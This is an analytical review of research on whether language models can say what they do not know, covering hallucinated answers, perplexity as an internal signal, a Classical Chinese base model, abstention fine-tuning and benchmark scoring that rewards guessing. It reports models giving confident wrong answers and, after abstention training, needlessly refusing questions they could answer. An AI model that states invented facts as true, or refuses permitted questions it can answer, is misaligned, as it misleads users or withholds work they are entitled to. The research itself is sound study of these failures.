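# Does a language model's knowledge of a topic predict whether it can say what it does not know about that topic?

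## What it means for a model to know a topic, know its limits and say so

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and writes by picking one piece after another. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns facts about people, places, laws and medicines that it can later reproduce, but it never learns all of them. When a question calls for a fact it lacks, the model can answer anyway or say that it does not know, and for most purposes saying so is much better.

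Knowing a topic well seems likely to help a model say what it does not know about that topic. A person who has read widely about the Han dynasty can usually tell you which of its battles they know nothing about, while a newcomer can't. But familiarity might also make it easier for the model to produce a wrong answer.

### A birthday the model does not have

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, to give Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. Kalai, the paper's first author, is a computer scientist at OpenAI and well known in his field. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

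Each of those dates is a hallucination, a false or invented answer that a model gives as if it were true. The prompt invited an admission of ignorance instead, an answer in which the model says it does not know. A model needs four things to get from the question to that admission, and it can fail at any of them.

A model stores knowledge during the longest phase of its training, when it learns only to predict text. Researchers call the result a base model. Learning patterns helps a model predict text, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so the model must have seen the date to know it. Kalai and colleagues infer that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on roughly 20% of birthdays or more, even if every date in the text is correct.

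Next, something inside the model has to differ between a date it knows and a date it doesn't. This signal can be anything measurable in the model's workings or its probabilities. One common measure is perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text lower probability. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of n pieces of text, given the pieces before it, then perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ). If a date counts as one piece, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 days has a perplexity of 365 on the true date, while a model that puts 90% on the true date has a perplexity of about 1.1. Base models can carry such a signal. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model purely on Classical Chinese, and its perplexity averaged 31 on real historical events and 75 on invented ones. However, researchers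 measure perplexity from outside the model, and odd wording can raise it as well as missing knowledge.

Any internal signal that a model lacks knowledge must also affect what it writes. A base model's training text contains "I don't know" many times, and the model will reproduce the phrase where such text tends to have it, which may be unrelated to what the model doesn't know. Developers usually teach a model to decline during post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They do so for several reasons, which makes refusals harder to interpret. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists three: the question may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values, for instance by endangering someone. Only a refusal for lack of knowledge is an admission of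 ignorance in the sense that matters here, but "I can't answer that" fits all three. A reply may also decline and offer a guess in the same sentence.

Some evidence suggests that the three reasons also differ inside the model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate direction for each, though the directions partly overlap. A direction here is a pattern in the model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to make the model decline more or less. The experiments covered only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the results may not hold for large ones.

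Finally, the model needs a threshold for how unsure it must be before it declines. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. They first had each model pick one of four answers and recorded how much probability it put on its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. Models tended to decline where their earlier confidence had been low, and this effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the other factors the researchers tested, such as the question's topic and wording. When they altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise its confidence, it declined less often, and when they lowered its confidence, it declined more often.

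This is good evidence that a model can use an internal signal to decide whether to answer, with two caveats. First, the researchers built their adjustment by contrasting trials according to the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so the adjustment may have partly acted directly on the model's tendency to decline. Second, their prompt explicitly urged caution. Even with that prompt, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

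Without such urging, a threshold can be so low that it has little effect. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 3 27B, and asked only for accurate and concise answers. The models answered 98.3% of the clear questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. That is about 270 wrong answers and 12 refusals, and most of the refusals were on questions missing their answer options. Across the clear questions and versions missing a key detail, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

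Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, which is higher than the zero for declining to answer. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would have an expected score of about −0.99, and declining would score higher.

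### Four outcomes

A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot, as judged by an outside tester. Its self-knowledge is its ability to tell which side of that boundary a question falls on. A model could know a great deal and have no self-knowledge, or know almost nothing and still decline every question it should.

Research on this began in earnest with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, for which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) called this ability self-knowledge and tested 20 models. GPT-4 did best, scoring 75.47% against 84.93% for human volunteers. Their unanswerable questions were ones nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone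 in the universe, so a high score does not show that a model can recognize when it lacks a fact that others know.

Crossing the boundary with the model's behaviour gives four outcomes:

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the fact** | Correct answer | Needless admission of ignorance |
| **It lacks the fact** | Hallucination | Accurate admission of ignorance |

The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. Some studies define it differently.

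The table simplifies the measurements behind it, partly because "has the fact" is a matter of degree. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates an outward boundary, the facts a model gets right under every wording the tester tries, from a wider parametric boundary, the facts it gets right under at least one possible wording. Both depend on a cut-off for how probable the right answer must be. If a model gives the right birthday in four tries out of ten, it knows the date at a cut-off of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Testers who use different cut-offs can therefore disagree about whether a refusal to answer was needless or accurate.

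When a model declines, as in the right-hand column, the tester cannot tell whether it knew the fact. The only way to find out is to also ask the question without letting the model decline, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their opening round. Even that is imperfect with four options, since random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right.

### Why counting admissions is not enough

Suppose a model declines 30% of the questions it cannot answer and none of the others. Give it 100 questions in each of two fields, one it knows well and one it knows badly:

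| | Has the fact | Lacks the fact | Declines | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-known field** | 80 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| **Little-known field** | 20 | 80 | 24 | 56 |

The model says it doesn't know four times as often in the field it knows badly, because it has more chances to decline there. Its self-knowledge is the same in both fields, and so is its hallucination rate, 70%. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that the model is more aware of its limits in that field, or more modest.

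A little algebra makes the point general. Let *a* be the share of questions whose answers the model has, *h* the rate at which it declines the questions it cannot answer, and *f* the rate at which it needlessly declines the ones it can. Out of *N* questions it will decline

*N* [(1 − *a*) *h* + *a f*].

If *h* and *f* stay fixed, each additional known fact changes the expected number of refusals by *f* − *h*. A model with any self-knowledge has *h* above *f*, so it should refuse fewer questions as its knowledge grows. We would therefore expect a study to find fewer refusals in familiar fields even if knowledge had no effect on self-knowledge.

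*h* and *f* may also change with knowledge, and the raw count can hide that completely. Suppose the model were twice as good at catching its gaps in the well-known field and declined 60% of them. It would then decline 12 times, still half as often as in the other field. Even if it caught every gap, it would decline 20 times, compared with 24 in the other field. In this example, admissions could become more frequent in the familiar field only if the model started declining questions whose answers it has. This is relevant to the "humility paradox", the name Chen and colleagues gave to their finding of more professed ignorance on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones.

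So a useful study has to report how often a model admits ignorance on questions it can't answer and how often it does so on questions it can. Together, these rates show the model's sensitivity, which is how well its admissions separate unknown questions from known ones, and its criterion, which is how readily it admits ignorance at all.

### Three versions of the question

Whether knowledge of a topic predicts admissions of ignorance depends on what one compares.

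The most direct test of self-knowledge compares questions within a single topic, for example by asking a model a hundred questions about Roman emperors and checking whether it declines the ones it would get wrong. But a model can do well on this test by judging how hard each question is in general, because the questions it gets wrong are mostly hard ones. Kadavath and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict its own success might be learning this general difficulty.

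One can instead keep the model fixed and compare topics, checking whether a model that is strong on Roman history and weak on Byzantine history catches a larger share of its gaps in Roman history. Sadi and colleagues provide partial evidence. Across clear questions and questions with a missing detail, their models got 57.4% of attempted specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones. The models gave only 12 refusals across all the clear questions, so admissions of ignorance could hardly have risen enough to match the higher error rate on specialist questions. The comparison is loose because more than half of the "specialist" questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. A model may fail those questions by repeating a common error rather than because it lacks expert knowledge.

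One can also compare models to see whether those that know more are better at admitting what they don't know. Yin and colleagues found that larger models generally scored higher on their test, but that Vicuna-13B, which had been further trained to follow instructions, beat LLaMA-65B, a base model five times its size. Post-training can evidently matter more than size, and probably more than the extra knowledge that comes with size. Comparisons between models are therefore hard to interpret, since two models rarely differ only in knowledge.

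Answering one of these versions of the question does not answer the others. A model might distinguish easy questions from hard ones within every topic and still be no better at it in the topics it knows best.

Four explanations could link a model's knowledge to its admissions of ignorance, and they predict different patterns. The simplest is that a model copies professions of ignorance from its training text, so they appear wherever that text had them, even on subjects the model knows well. Second, a model may treat a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer. It would then decline less often about famous people whether or not it knew the particular fact, and would tend to get questions such as a well-known computer scientist's birthday wrong. Third, a model may need to know a topic to notice gaps in its knowledge, just as it is hard to notice that a king is missing from a list without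 knowing the rest of the list. If so, models that know more should admit ignorance more accurately. Finally, post-training may set how readily a model declines, perhaps at different levels for different kinds of question. Its admissions would then depend on what its developers rewarded as much as on what it knows.

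## The experiment in which a model professed ignorance mostly about familiar subjects

Copying is easiest to study in a model that has had no post-training, because nobody has taught it when to decline to answer. Chen and colleagues trained such a model only on Classical Chinese, the language in which Chinese officials, scholars and monks wrote from antiquity until the early twentieth century. Classical Chinese suits this purpose because its writers had many set phrases for professing ignorance and did not write about modern subjects such as smartphones.

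The corpus combines 15,687 texts from a digital library of old works, including dynastic histories, Buddhist sutras, Confucian classics and medical books, with about 345,000 poems and a long chronicle, the *Zizhi Tongjian*. The researchers removed every Latin letter and Arabic numeral, which left 1.56 billion tokens (the units into which a model divides text, here roughly one character each). The model has 318 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and took about ten hours to train on a single graphics card. It is tiny by current standards, so its results may not carry over to the models people use.

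The paper's main claims are that the model's perplexity separates real history from invented history, and that the model shows the humility paradox, professing ignorance mostly about familiar subjects.

### Perplexity on real and invented history

The researchers wrote three groups of 92 short prompts in the style of a chronicle to test for an internal signal. One group describes real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out of Longxi under Emperor Wu of Han. Another describes fabricated events, such as Emperor Taizong ordering the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. The third group is semi-fabricated and attaches an invented act to a real event. In one of these prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he did in life, and presents the art of flying.

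Average perplexity was highest for the semi-fabricated events, at 132.8, compared with 74.7 for the fabricated events and 31.3 for the real ones. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ for real against fabricated). Chen and colleagues suggest that the model predicts certain deeds when it is given a famous name, so perplexity is higher for an invented deed than for an event that is invented throughout. That may be right, but flying is also more unusual than a military campaign, regardless of who does it.

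The two groups overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. Standard deviations were 26.3 for the real events and 52.5 for the fabricated ones. If both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen fabricated event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the printed examples, some fabricated prompts have lower perplexity than real ones. A fabricated prompt in which a star falls on the capital and turns into a giant has a perplexity of 21.7, while the prompt about Li Jing's real campaign against the Turks has a perplexity of 27.1. Chinese chronicles contain many omens, so text about a falling star should be easy for the model to predict.

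It is also a little unclear what the signal measures. The researchers found each complete real prompt in the corpus at most once, and they conclude that the model had combined facts rather than memorized sentences. However, "Huo Qubing marched out of Longxi" appears 40 times in the corpus, while "conquer the Arab Empire" never appears, so the model may have memorized the key phrase. That would still be knowledge of a kind, but it wouldn't show that the model could answer a question about where Huo Qubing marched from.

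A model would also have difficulty using perplexity to decide when to decline. A broader set of ordinary Classical Chinese prompts had an average perplexity of 229, far higher than the prompts about invented history. A rule to decline whenever perplexity exceeded 100 would probably reject some familiar prompts and accept most of those about fabricated events. Perplexity works here because the researchers compared prompts of the same style, whereas a model answering a user's question has no matched prompt to compare it with.

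The researchers ran the same kind of test, with 30 prompts per group, on two other families of base models. One was GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, and the other was rinna, which was trained on Japanese Wikipedia and web text.

| Model | Parameters | Real | Fabricated | Semi-fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classical Chinese** | 318M | 31.3 | 74.7 | 132.8 |
| **GPT-2 Small** | 124M | 26.6 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
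| **GPT-2 Medium** | 355M | 16.4 | 34.4 | 53.2 |
| **GPT-2 Large** | 774M | 12.0 | 29.7 | 45.4 |
| **GPT-2 XL** | 1,558M | 10.2 | 25.7 | 39.5 |
| **rinna Small** | 110M | 251.8 | 138.3 | 136.5 |
| **rinna Medium** | 336M | 122.0 | 94.7 | 83.9 |
| **rinna 1B** | 1,303M | 38.9 | 61.1 | 66.4 |

All four GPT-2 models had higher perplexity on invented history than on real history, and the ratio between the two rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 2.5 in the largest. The two smaller rinna models showed no significant difference, and their average perplexity was lower on invented history. So perplexity distinguished invented from real history in six of the eight models, and the difference seems to be greater in bigger models.

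### Counting professions of ignorance

For the second claim, Chen and colleagues had the Chinese model write 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and searched them for a fixed list of phrases they call epistemic markers. The list includes plain negations such as 不知 ("do not know") and 未闻 ("have not heard"), courtly formulas such as 臣愚 ("your foolish minister"), rhetorical questions such as 安知 ("how could one know") and equivocations such as 未必 ("not necessarily").

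They did this for in-distribution questions, which resemble the training text, and for out-of-distribution questions, which don't. They repeated it at seven checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points during training. Averaged over the checkpoints, markers of ignorance appeared in only 8.3% of continuations on in-distribution questions and 3.5% on out-of-distribution ones.

The paper's supplement includes some of the model's replies to out-of-distribution prompts, which are very fluent. When asked what the internet is, the model produces what looks like a Qing dynasty decree about manufacturing, with punishments for negligent officials. When asked about Bitcoin, whose Chinese name ends in an old word for a ceremonial gift, it explains which jades a feudal lord should present to the king. Given a semi-fabricated prompt in which the admiral Zheng He brings home the art of flight,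 the model writes that the emperor tests the art in the palace garden, is delighted, and orders ten flying ships to patrol the coast.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rate on such questions to the etiquette of the Chinese court. A minister replying to the emperor would often begin, out of courtesy, with 臣愚不知, "this foolish minister does not know", and then give a detailed and confident answer. A model that learns to predict such texts learns to use the phrase when answering the kinds of questions courtiers received. A question about the internet is unlike anything in those texts, so it doesn't prompt the phrase.

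On this account, the model's admissions of ignorance do not reflect what it knows. In the earlier formula, *f* would be higher than *h*, and admissions would become more common as knowledge grows.

### Whether the reversal is real

The gap between 8.3% and 3.5% has a p-value of 0.023, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if there were no true difference and the seven checkpoints were independent measurements. But the checkpoints come from one training run, so neighbouring ones are similar. If the correlation between neighbours were 0.5, the seven checkpoints would carry about as much information as three independent ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the effect "suggestive rather than definitive". They did not correct the p-value for the number of comparisons they made.

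A second training run would help, though perhaps less than expected, because a retrained Chinese model would probably behave much like the original. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports on 45 extra training runs of a family of English models, for a total of ten at each of five sizes, and finds that language modelling was largely stable across runs, with some exceptions. However, that finding concerns general behaviour, and the rate of a few rare phrases could vary more between runs.

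The choice of questions is a bigger problem, because the paper doesn't give the number of Chinese questions behind the two percentages. If there were ten familiar questions, and one drew a polite stock phrase professing ignorance in half of its continuations, that question alone would add five percentage points to the average, which is the entire gap. Testing the same questions at seven checkpoints would make the gap look consistent but wouldn't show that it holds for other questions.

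The paper also describes the rate on unfamiliar questions inconsistently, as moving between about 2% and 8% in one place and as stable at 2–4% in another.

A keyword count can also include text in which the model is not professing ignorance. A chronicle saying that a general did not know the enemy was near contains 不知. So does 莫不知, which means "everyone knows" (literally, "there is no one who does not know"). *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which also counts hedges from a word list, ignores a match when a word such as "not" or "never" comes just before it. Chen and colleagues describe no such filter.

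A fixed list also misses phrases. One fabricated prompt has the statesman Zhuge Liang capture Chang'an, which he never did, and the model continues in the voice of a minister who calls himself stubborn and dull (臣以顽钝). The count leaves out this courtly humility formula because its words are not on the list. One example can't overturn an average, but here a fabricated prompt produces the behaviour that the paper associates with familiar questions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a more flexible method, in which a language model reads each answer and picks out the hedges it finds. A similar method might have caught the minister's phrase, though someone would have to check the model's reading of Classical Chinese.

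Even a perfect count would not show what the model knew, because the researchers sorted questions by whether they resembled the training text and did not score whether the model could answer them. A small model lacks the answers to many questions in a familiar style. For instance, after the real prompt about Huo Qubing, it writes that the general dug up gold coins shaped like dragons and snakes. GPT-2 XL writes a correct sentence about the first Moon landing, then dates the first Space Shuttle mission to 1972, nine years too early. If the Chinese model said "I do not know" to a familiar question that it would have got wrong, the admission would be accurate, even if the model produced it by copying. The experiment therefore can't give values for *h* and *f*, and it can't show that the model admitted ignorance on the wrong questions.

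### Whether the model copied a courtesy

Other research supports the general idea that models copy expressions of doubt from their training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) used trivia questions and began the model's answer with one of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's". GPT-3's accuracy averaged 47% after phrases that expressed doubt and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty.

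Zhou and colleagues then looked at a popular training dataset and found that on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tend to go with answers, while expressions of certainty tend to go with questions. A person who writes "I think it's" is usually about to give an answer, and a model trained on many such pages may do the same after a similar phrase. The courtier's "this foolish minister does not know" would likewise signal that an answer is coming. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers supplied the uncertain phrases themselves and did not change the training data to see whether the effect went away.

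The phrases could also plausibly come from courtesy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research finding that people hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, such as a manager or a parent. Ministers addressing an emperor would be an extreme case. Ulmer and colleagues also found that how often such phrases appear depends heavily on the kind of text, and that five commercial models used them more or less often depending on the subject and the conversation.

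None of this shows that courtly manners produced the gap in the Chinese model. If they did, formulas such as 臣愚 should account for most of the extra markers on familiar questions, and a confident answer should usually follow them. Chen and colleagues report only the overall rates, not how often each marker occurred or what followed it. None of the 24 Chinese outputs in the supplement contains a phrase from the list, but at the reported rates one would expect only about one, so the sample doesn't settle the question.

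The same numbers may also arise because familiar questions lead the model to write more dialogue, since many of the listed phrases belong to dialogue and argument. When a question about the internet leads it to write an official decree, the text has no speaker to say "how could one know". The model would still be copying, but courtesy would have little to do with it.

The researchers could have tested their account by deleting the courtly formulas from the corpus, or moving them to other kinds of question, and retraining the model, which would have taken only ten hours. They did not alter any corpus, so the link between the formulas and the gap remains an inference from how Classical Chinese texts read.

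Chen and colleagues compared languages instead. The GPT-2 models showed no significant difference in professed ignorance between familiar and unfamiliar questions, and neither did the rinna models, which hardly ever used a marker of ignorance. The researchers take this as evidence that each model imitates its own training text, since courtiers profess ignorance in their writing, but such statements appear only now and then on web pages and almost never in encyclopedias.

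The GPT-2 test used only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the rinna test used only 5 of each. With so few questions, a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The highest rate for any rinna model was 0.7%, or one continuation in 150. This low rate in Japanese is more informative and fits the encyclopedic style of much of the training text, but the three families also differ in size, amount of training text and the questions they received. The paper's claim that training conventions "entirely" determine how often models express uncertainty goes well beyond what three corpora can show.

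### A signal without the words

The evidence is stronger for the gap between perplexity and expressed doubt, which doesn't depend on the reversal being real. In six of the eight models, perplexity distinguished real from invented history, but none of the six professed ignorance significantly more often on unfamiliar questions.

For GPT-2 and rinna, the researchers measured perplexity on statements about historical events but professed ignorance on a separate set of questions, which weakens the result. The models may have had no useful signal on those questions, which would be enough to explain their failure to profess ignorance. The researchers also claim that the signal grows during training while professed ignorance stays flat, but they tracked that growth on only three prompts per group. With so few prompts, the difference between real and fabricated events was not significant even at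 the end of training (p = 0.27). The comparison between small and large GPT-2 models is better evidence that the signal grows.

The historical prompts were also unlikely to elicit objections. Each is an unfinished sentence, and a base model is trained to predict how text continues. A text that begins by saying that Napoleon won at Waterloo, such as a novel, usually continues as if he did. A model that continues it the same way may be predicting the text correctly, regardless of what it has stored about Waterloo.

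The models' continuations did not always agree with the prompt's premise. According to the supplement, GPT-2 XL "never questions the premise", but when a prompt states that the ancient Romans built a working telescope, the model continues that "they didn't know how to do it", which is close to a correction. The words "didn't know" here describe the Romans, not the model.

Other research makes it more likely that base models carry a usable signal. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) sampled several answers to each question and treated a model as more confident the more its answers agreed in meaning. By this measure, base models were well calibrated on open-ended questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matched how often they were right. This measure is closer to self-knowledge than perplexity on a chronicle is, because it concerns the model's own answers. But something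 outside the model still has to collect and compare those answers, and a single reply may not show how much the others would have varied.

These results are good evidence that a model can contain a sign of its own ignorance without expressing it in words. They don't establish the stronger conclusion that a model needs explicit training to say "I don't know" at the right moments. The largest model Chen and colleagues tested has about 1.6 billion parameters, and they didn't train any model to decline questions and compare it with the original. Larger base models might do better, and so might a small one trained on text by people who said they didn't know only when they didn't.

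## How training teaches a model when to say it does not know

Developers can make training text for a particular model by testing which questions it gets wrong and writing "I don't know" as the answer to those. This way, they do not have to find text whose writers admitted ignorance only when they lacked the answer.

### Labelling a model's gaps

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used about 87,600 quiz questions to teach Llama-2-7b-chat, a small assistant from Meta, to say when it does not know an answer. The model answered each question ten times, and a program checked each reply. If all ten replies were right, the researchers kept one as the target answer. If any reply was wrong, they used a set sentence instead, saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They then continued the model's training on these pairs of questions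 and answers, a step called fine-tuning.

Llama-2-7b-chat almost never declined to answer before this training. Afterwards, on 11,313 new questions, it declined 84% of those it did not know by the ten-out-of-ten standard (*h* = 0.84), but also 43% of those it did know (*f* = 0.43).

To reduce the needless refusals, Cheng and colleagues tried preference training, which uses pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more probable. They ranked a right answer above a refusal when the model knew the answer, and a refusal above a wrong answer when it did not. The model then answered 39% of all questions correctly, up from 29%, but it declined only 70% of the questions it could not answer. Much of the improvement came from the model declining less often in general.

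The paper's main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines when the answer is unknown to it. The rate was 67% when the researchers simply told the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, and 79% with their best method. The truthful rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. In a second set, taken from real Google searches, 75.35% of the questions counted as unknown, so a model that declined every question would have scored 75.35%, higher than the best trained model's 72.30%.

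The same problem affects the comparison between large and small models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a truthful rate 5.8 points higher than the 7-billion one, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at telling what they know from what they don't. But the larger model also answered twice as many questions correctly, which raises the truthful rate by itself. Of the questions it either got wrong or rightly declined, it declined 72%, compared with 89% for the smaller model. Of those it either got right or needlessly declined, it declined 16%, compared with 40%. So the larger model declined needlessly less often, but it also answered a larger share of the questions it should have declined.

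The labels probably explain part of this. A model that knows more answers gets fewer refusals in its training data, and the researchers found that models decline less often when their training data contain fewer refusals. Knowledge can therefore change how often a model says it does not know without changing how well it can tell what it knows.

### Training on another model's gaps

This training method is meant to teach a model to refuse questions that it lacks the knowledge to answer itself. To test whether the labels need to reflect the model's own knowledge, Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from the answers of two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. Its truthful rate fell from 75% with its own labels to 69% with Mistral's and 62% with Baichuan's.

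A fall in the truthful rate could come from lower sensitivity or from a change in how readily the model declines. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate the two. Its measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model declines known and unknown questions equally often, *d′* is zero. If its confidence follows bell curves of equal width for known and unknown questions, *d′* stays the same when the model merely becomes readier to decline. The published rates give these values:

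| Source of the labels | Declines unknown (*h*) | Declines known (*f*) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama's own answers** | 84% | 43% | 1.18 |
| **Mistral's answers** | 92% | 61% | 1.13 |
| **Baichuan's answers** | 97% | 81% | 0.95 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be trained on its own labels. Training on another model's labels did sharply increase needless refusals, but sensitivity hardly fell with Mistral's labels, so most of the damage came from the model refusing too readily.

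This makes it less clear what the training teaches, because two explanations predict the same results here. Llama may have learned which questions are hard for models in general, a possibility Kadavath and colleagues warned about. Or Mistral's knowledge gaps may overlap with Llama's enough that the labels borrowed from Mistral still taught Llama to use its own internal signal.

### Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning

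*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) treats knowledge as a matter of degree. Its researchers, at the Korean company NAVER Cloud and two universities, sampled five answers per question from Llama 3.2-3B, a base model, and put different worked examples in the prompt each time. They then gave each question *q* a knowledge score,

*K*(*q*) = (1/*S*) Σ *m*(*r̂ᵢ*, *r\**),

where *S* is the number of samples, *r̂ᵢ* is the *i*-th answer, *r\** is the correct answer, and *m* is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Another language model, Gemma-3 12B, decided whether they matched. It agreed with a human annotator on more than 93% of the replies they both judged.

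The score determines how strongly each question affects the fine-tuning. A question's weight is (*S* × *K* + 1)/(*S* + 1), which is 1 for a question the model always got right and 1/6 for one it never did. This weighting is based on earlier work by Kang, Gekhman and others suggesting that fine-tuning a model on facts it never learned teaches it to answer without knowledge. The effect may depend on how long the training lasts, since Kalai and colleagues note that hallucinations in Gekhman's experiments could fall at first and rise only later.

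For questions with a score of zero, the researchers kept the correct answer as the target but added a special marker for "I don't know" after it. The trained model therefore still gives an answer when it uses the marker, so the marker is closer to a warning than a refusal.

On questions the model had not been trained on, the marker became steadily rarer as the knowledge score rose, the opposite of the humility paradox. The training was designed to produce this pattern, but it is still informative that the pattern carried over to new questions.

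The gradual slope is less informative, because the labels alone could produce it. The researchers added the marker only when all five sampled answers were wrong, but five samples give only a rough measure of knowledge. A model that gets a question right 20% of the time will miss it five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. At 40%, the probability is 8%. Some questions the model partly knew therefore carried the marker in training, so even a model that had learned the labels perfectly would show a gradual slope.

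The researchers compared their method with R-Tuning, an earlier method that simply sorts questions into known and unknown. Here *h* is the share of wrong answers with the marker and *f* the share of correct answers with it:

| Questions | Method | Answers correct | *h* | *f* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General (HaluEval)** | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 56.1% | 11.4% | 1.36 |
| | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 89.5% | 50.2% | 1.25 |
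| **Medical (MedQA)** | Knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 51.1% | 21.6% | 0.81 |
| | R-Tuning | 19.7% | 89.6% | 75.3% | 0.58 |
| **Science (SciQ)** | Knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 1.02 |
| | R-Tuning | 64.6% | 73.7% | 44.4% | 0.78 |

The values of *d′* are again calculated from the published rates. The new method separated right from wrong answers somewhat better on all three sets, but it mainly made the model much less likely to use the marker. It greatly reduced false warnings but left 78% of the wrong science answers unmarked. The paper's third measure, the share of marked answers that were wrong, reached 91.2% on the medical questions. Marking answers at random would have scored 81.5%, because that is the share of all the model's medical answers that were wrong.

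Much of the change in readiness comes from weighting the questions differently. When the researchers gave every question the same weight, the share of correct answers with the marker roughly doubled, from 11.4% to 22.3% on the general questions and from 21.6% to 41.8% on the medical ones. A second small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, also put the marker on far fewer correct answers under knowledge-weighted training than under R-Tuning.

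The model also marked more of its correct general answers when it had to produce the marker before answering (26.8%) than when the marker came last (11.4%). With the marker first, a larger share of the marked answers were correct. The model may be better at judging an answer it has already written than at predicting whether it will get the question right.

### Why developers may train models to guess

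Companies also choose between versions of a model by their scores on standard tests, most of which reward guessing, as in the birthday example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, and describe a way to choose how confident a model should be before it answers.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and declining earns 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

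*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, so answering pays when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

The threshold is zero when a wrong answer costs nothing, 50% when it costs 1 point, 75% when it costs 3 and 90% when it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though perhaps less than it gives to a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

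Two OpenAI models have similar accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but decline to answer at very different rates. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earned one point and declining earned none, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score higher with any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

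The *Nature* paper also tests whether scoring by accuracy discourages a simple remedy for hallucination. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if its two answers were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. But with a point deducted for each wrong answer, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for Gemini 3 Pro and for the three other models tested.

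This account is convincing about what the tests reward, but less so about why today's models hallucinate, because the researchers did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare them. GPT-5-thinking-mini also shows that a developer can accept slightly lower accuracy to get far fewer errors.

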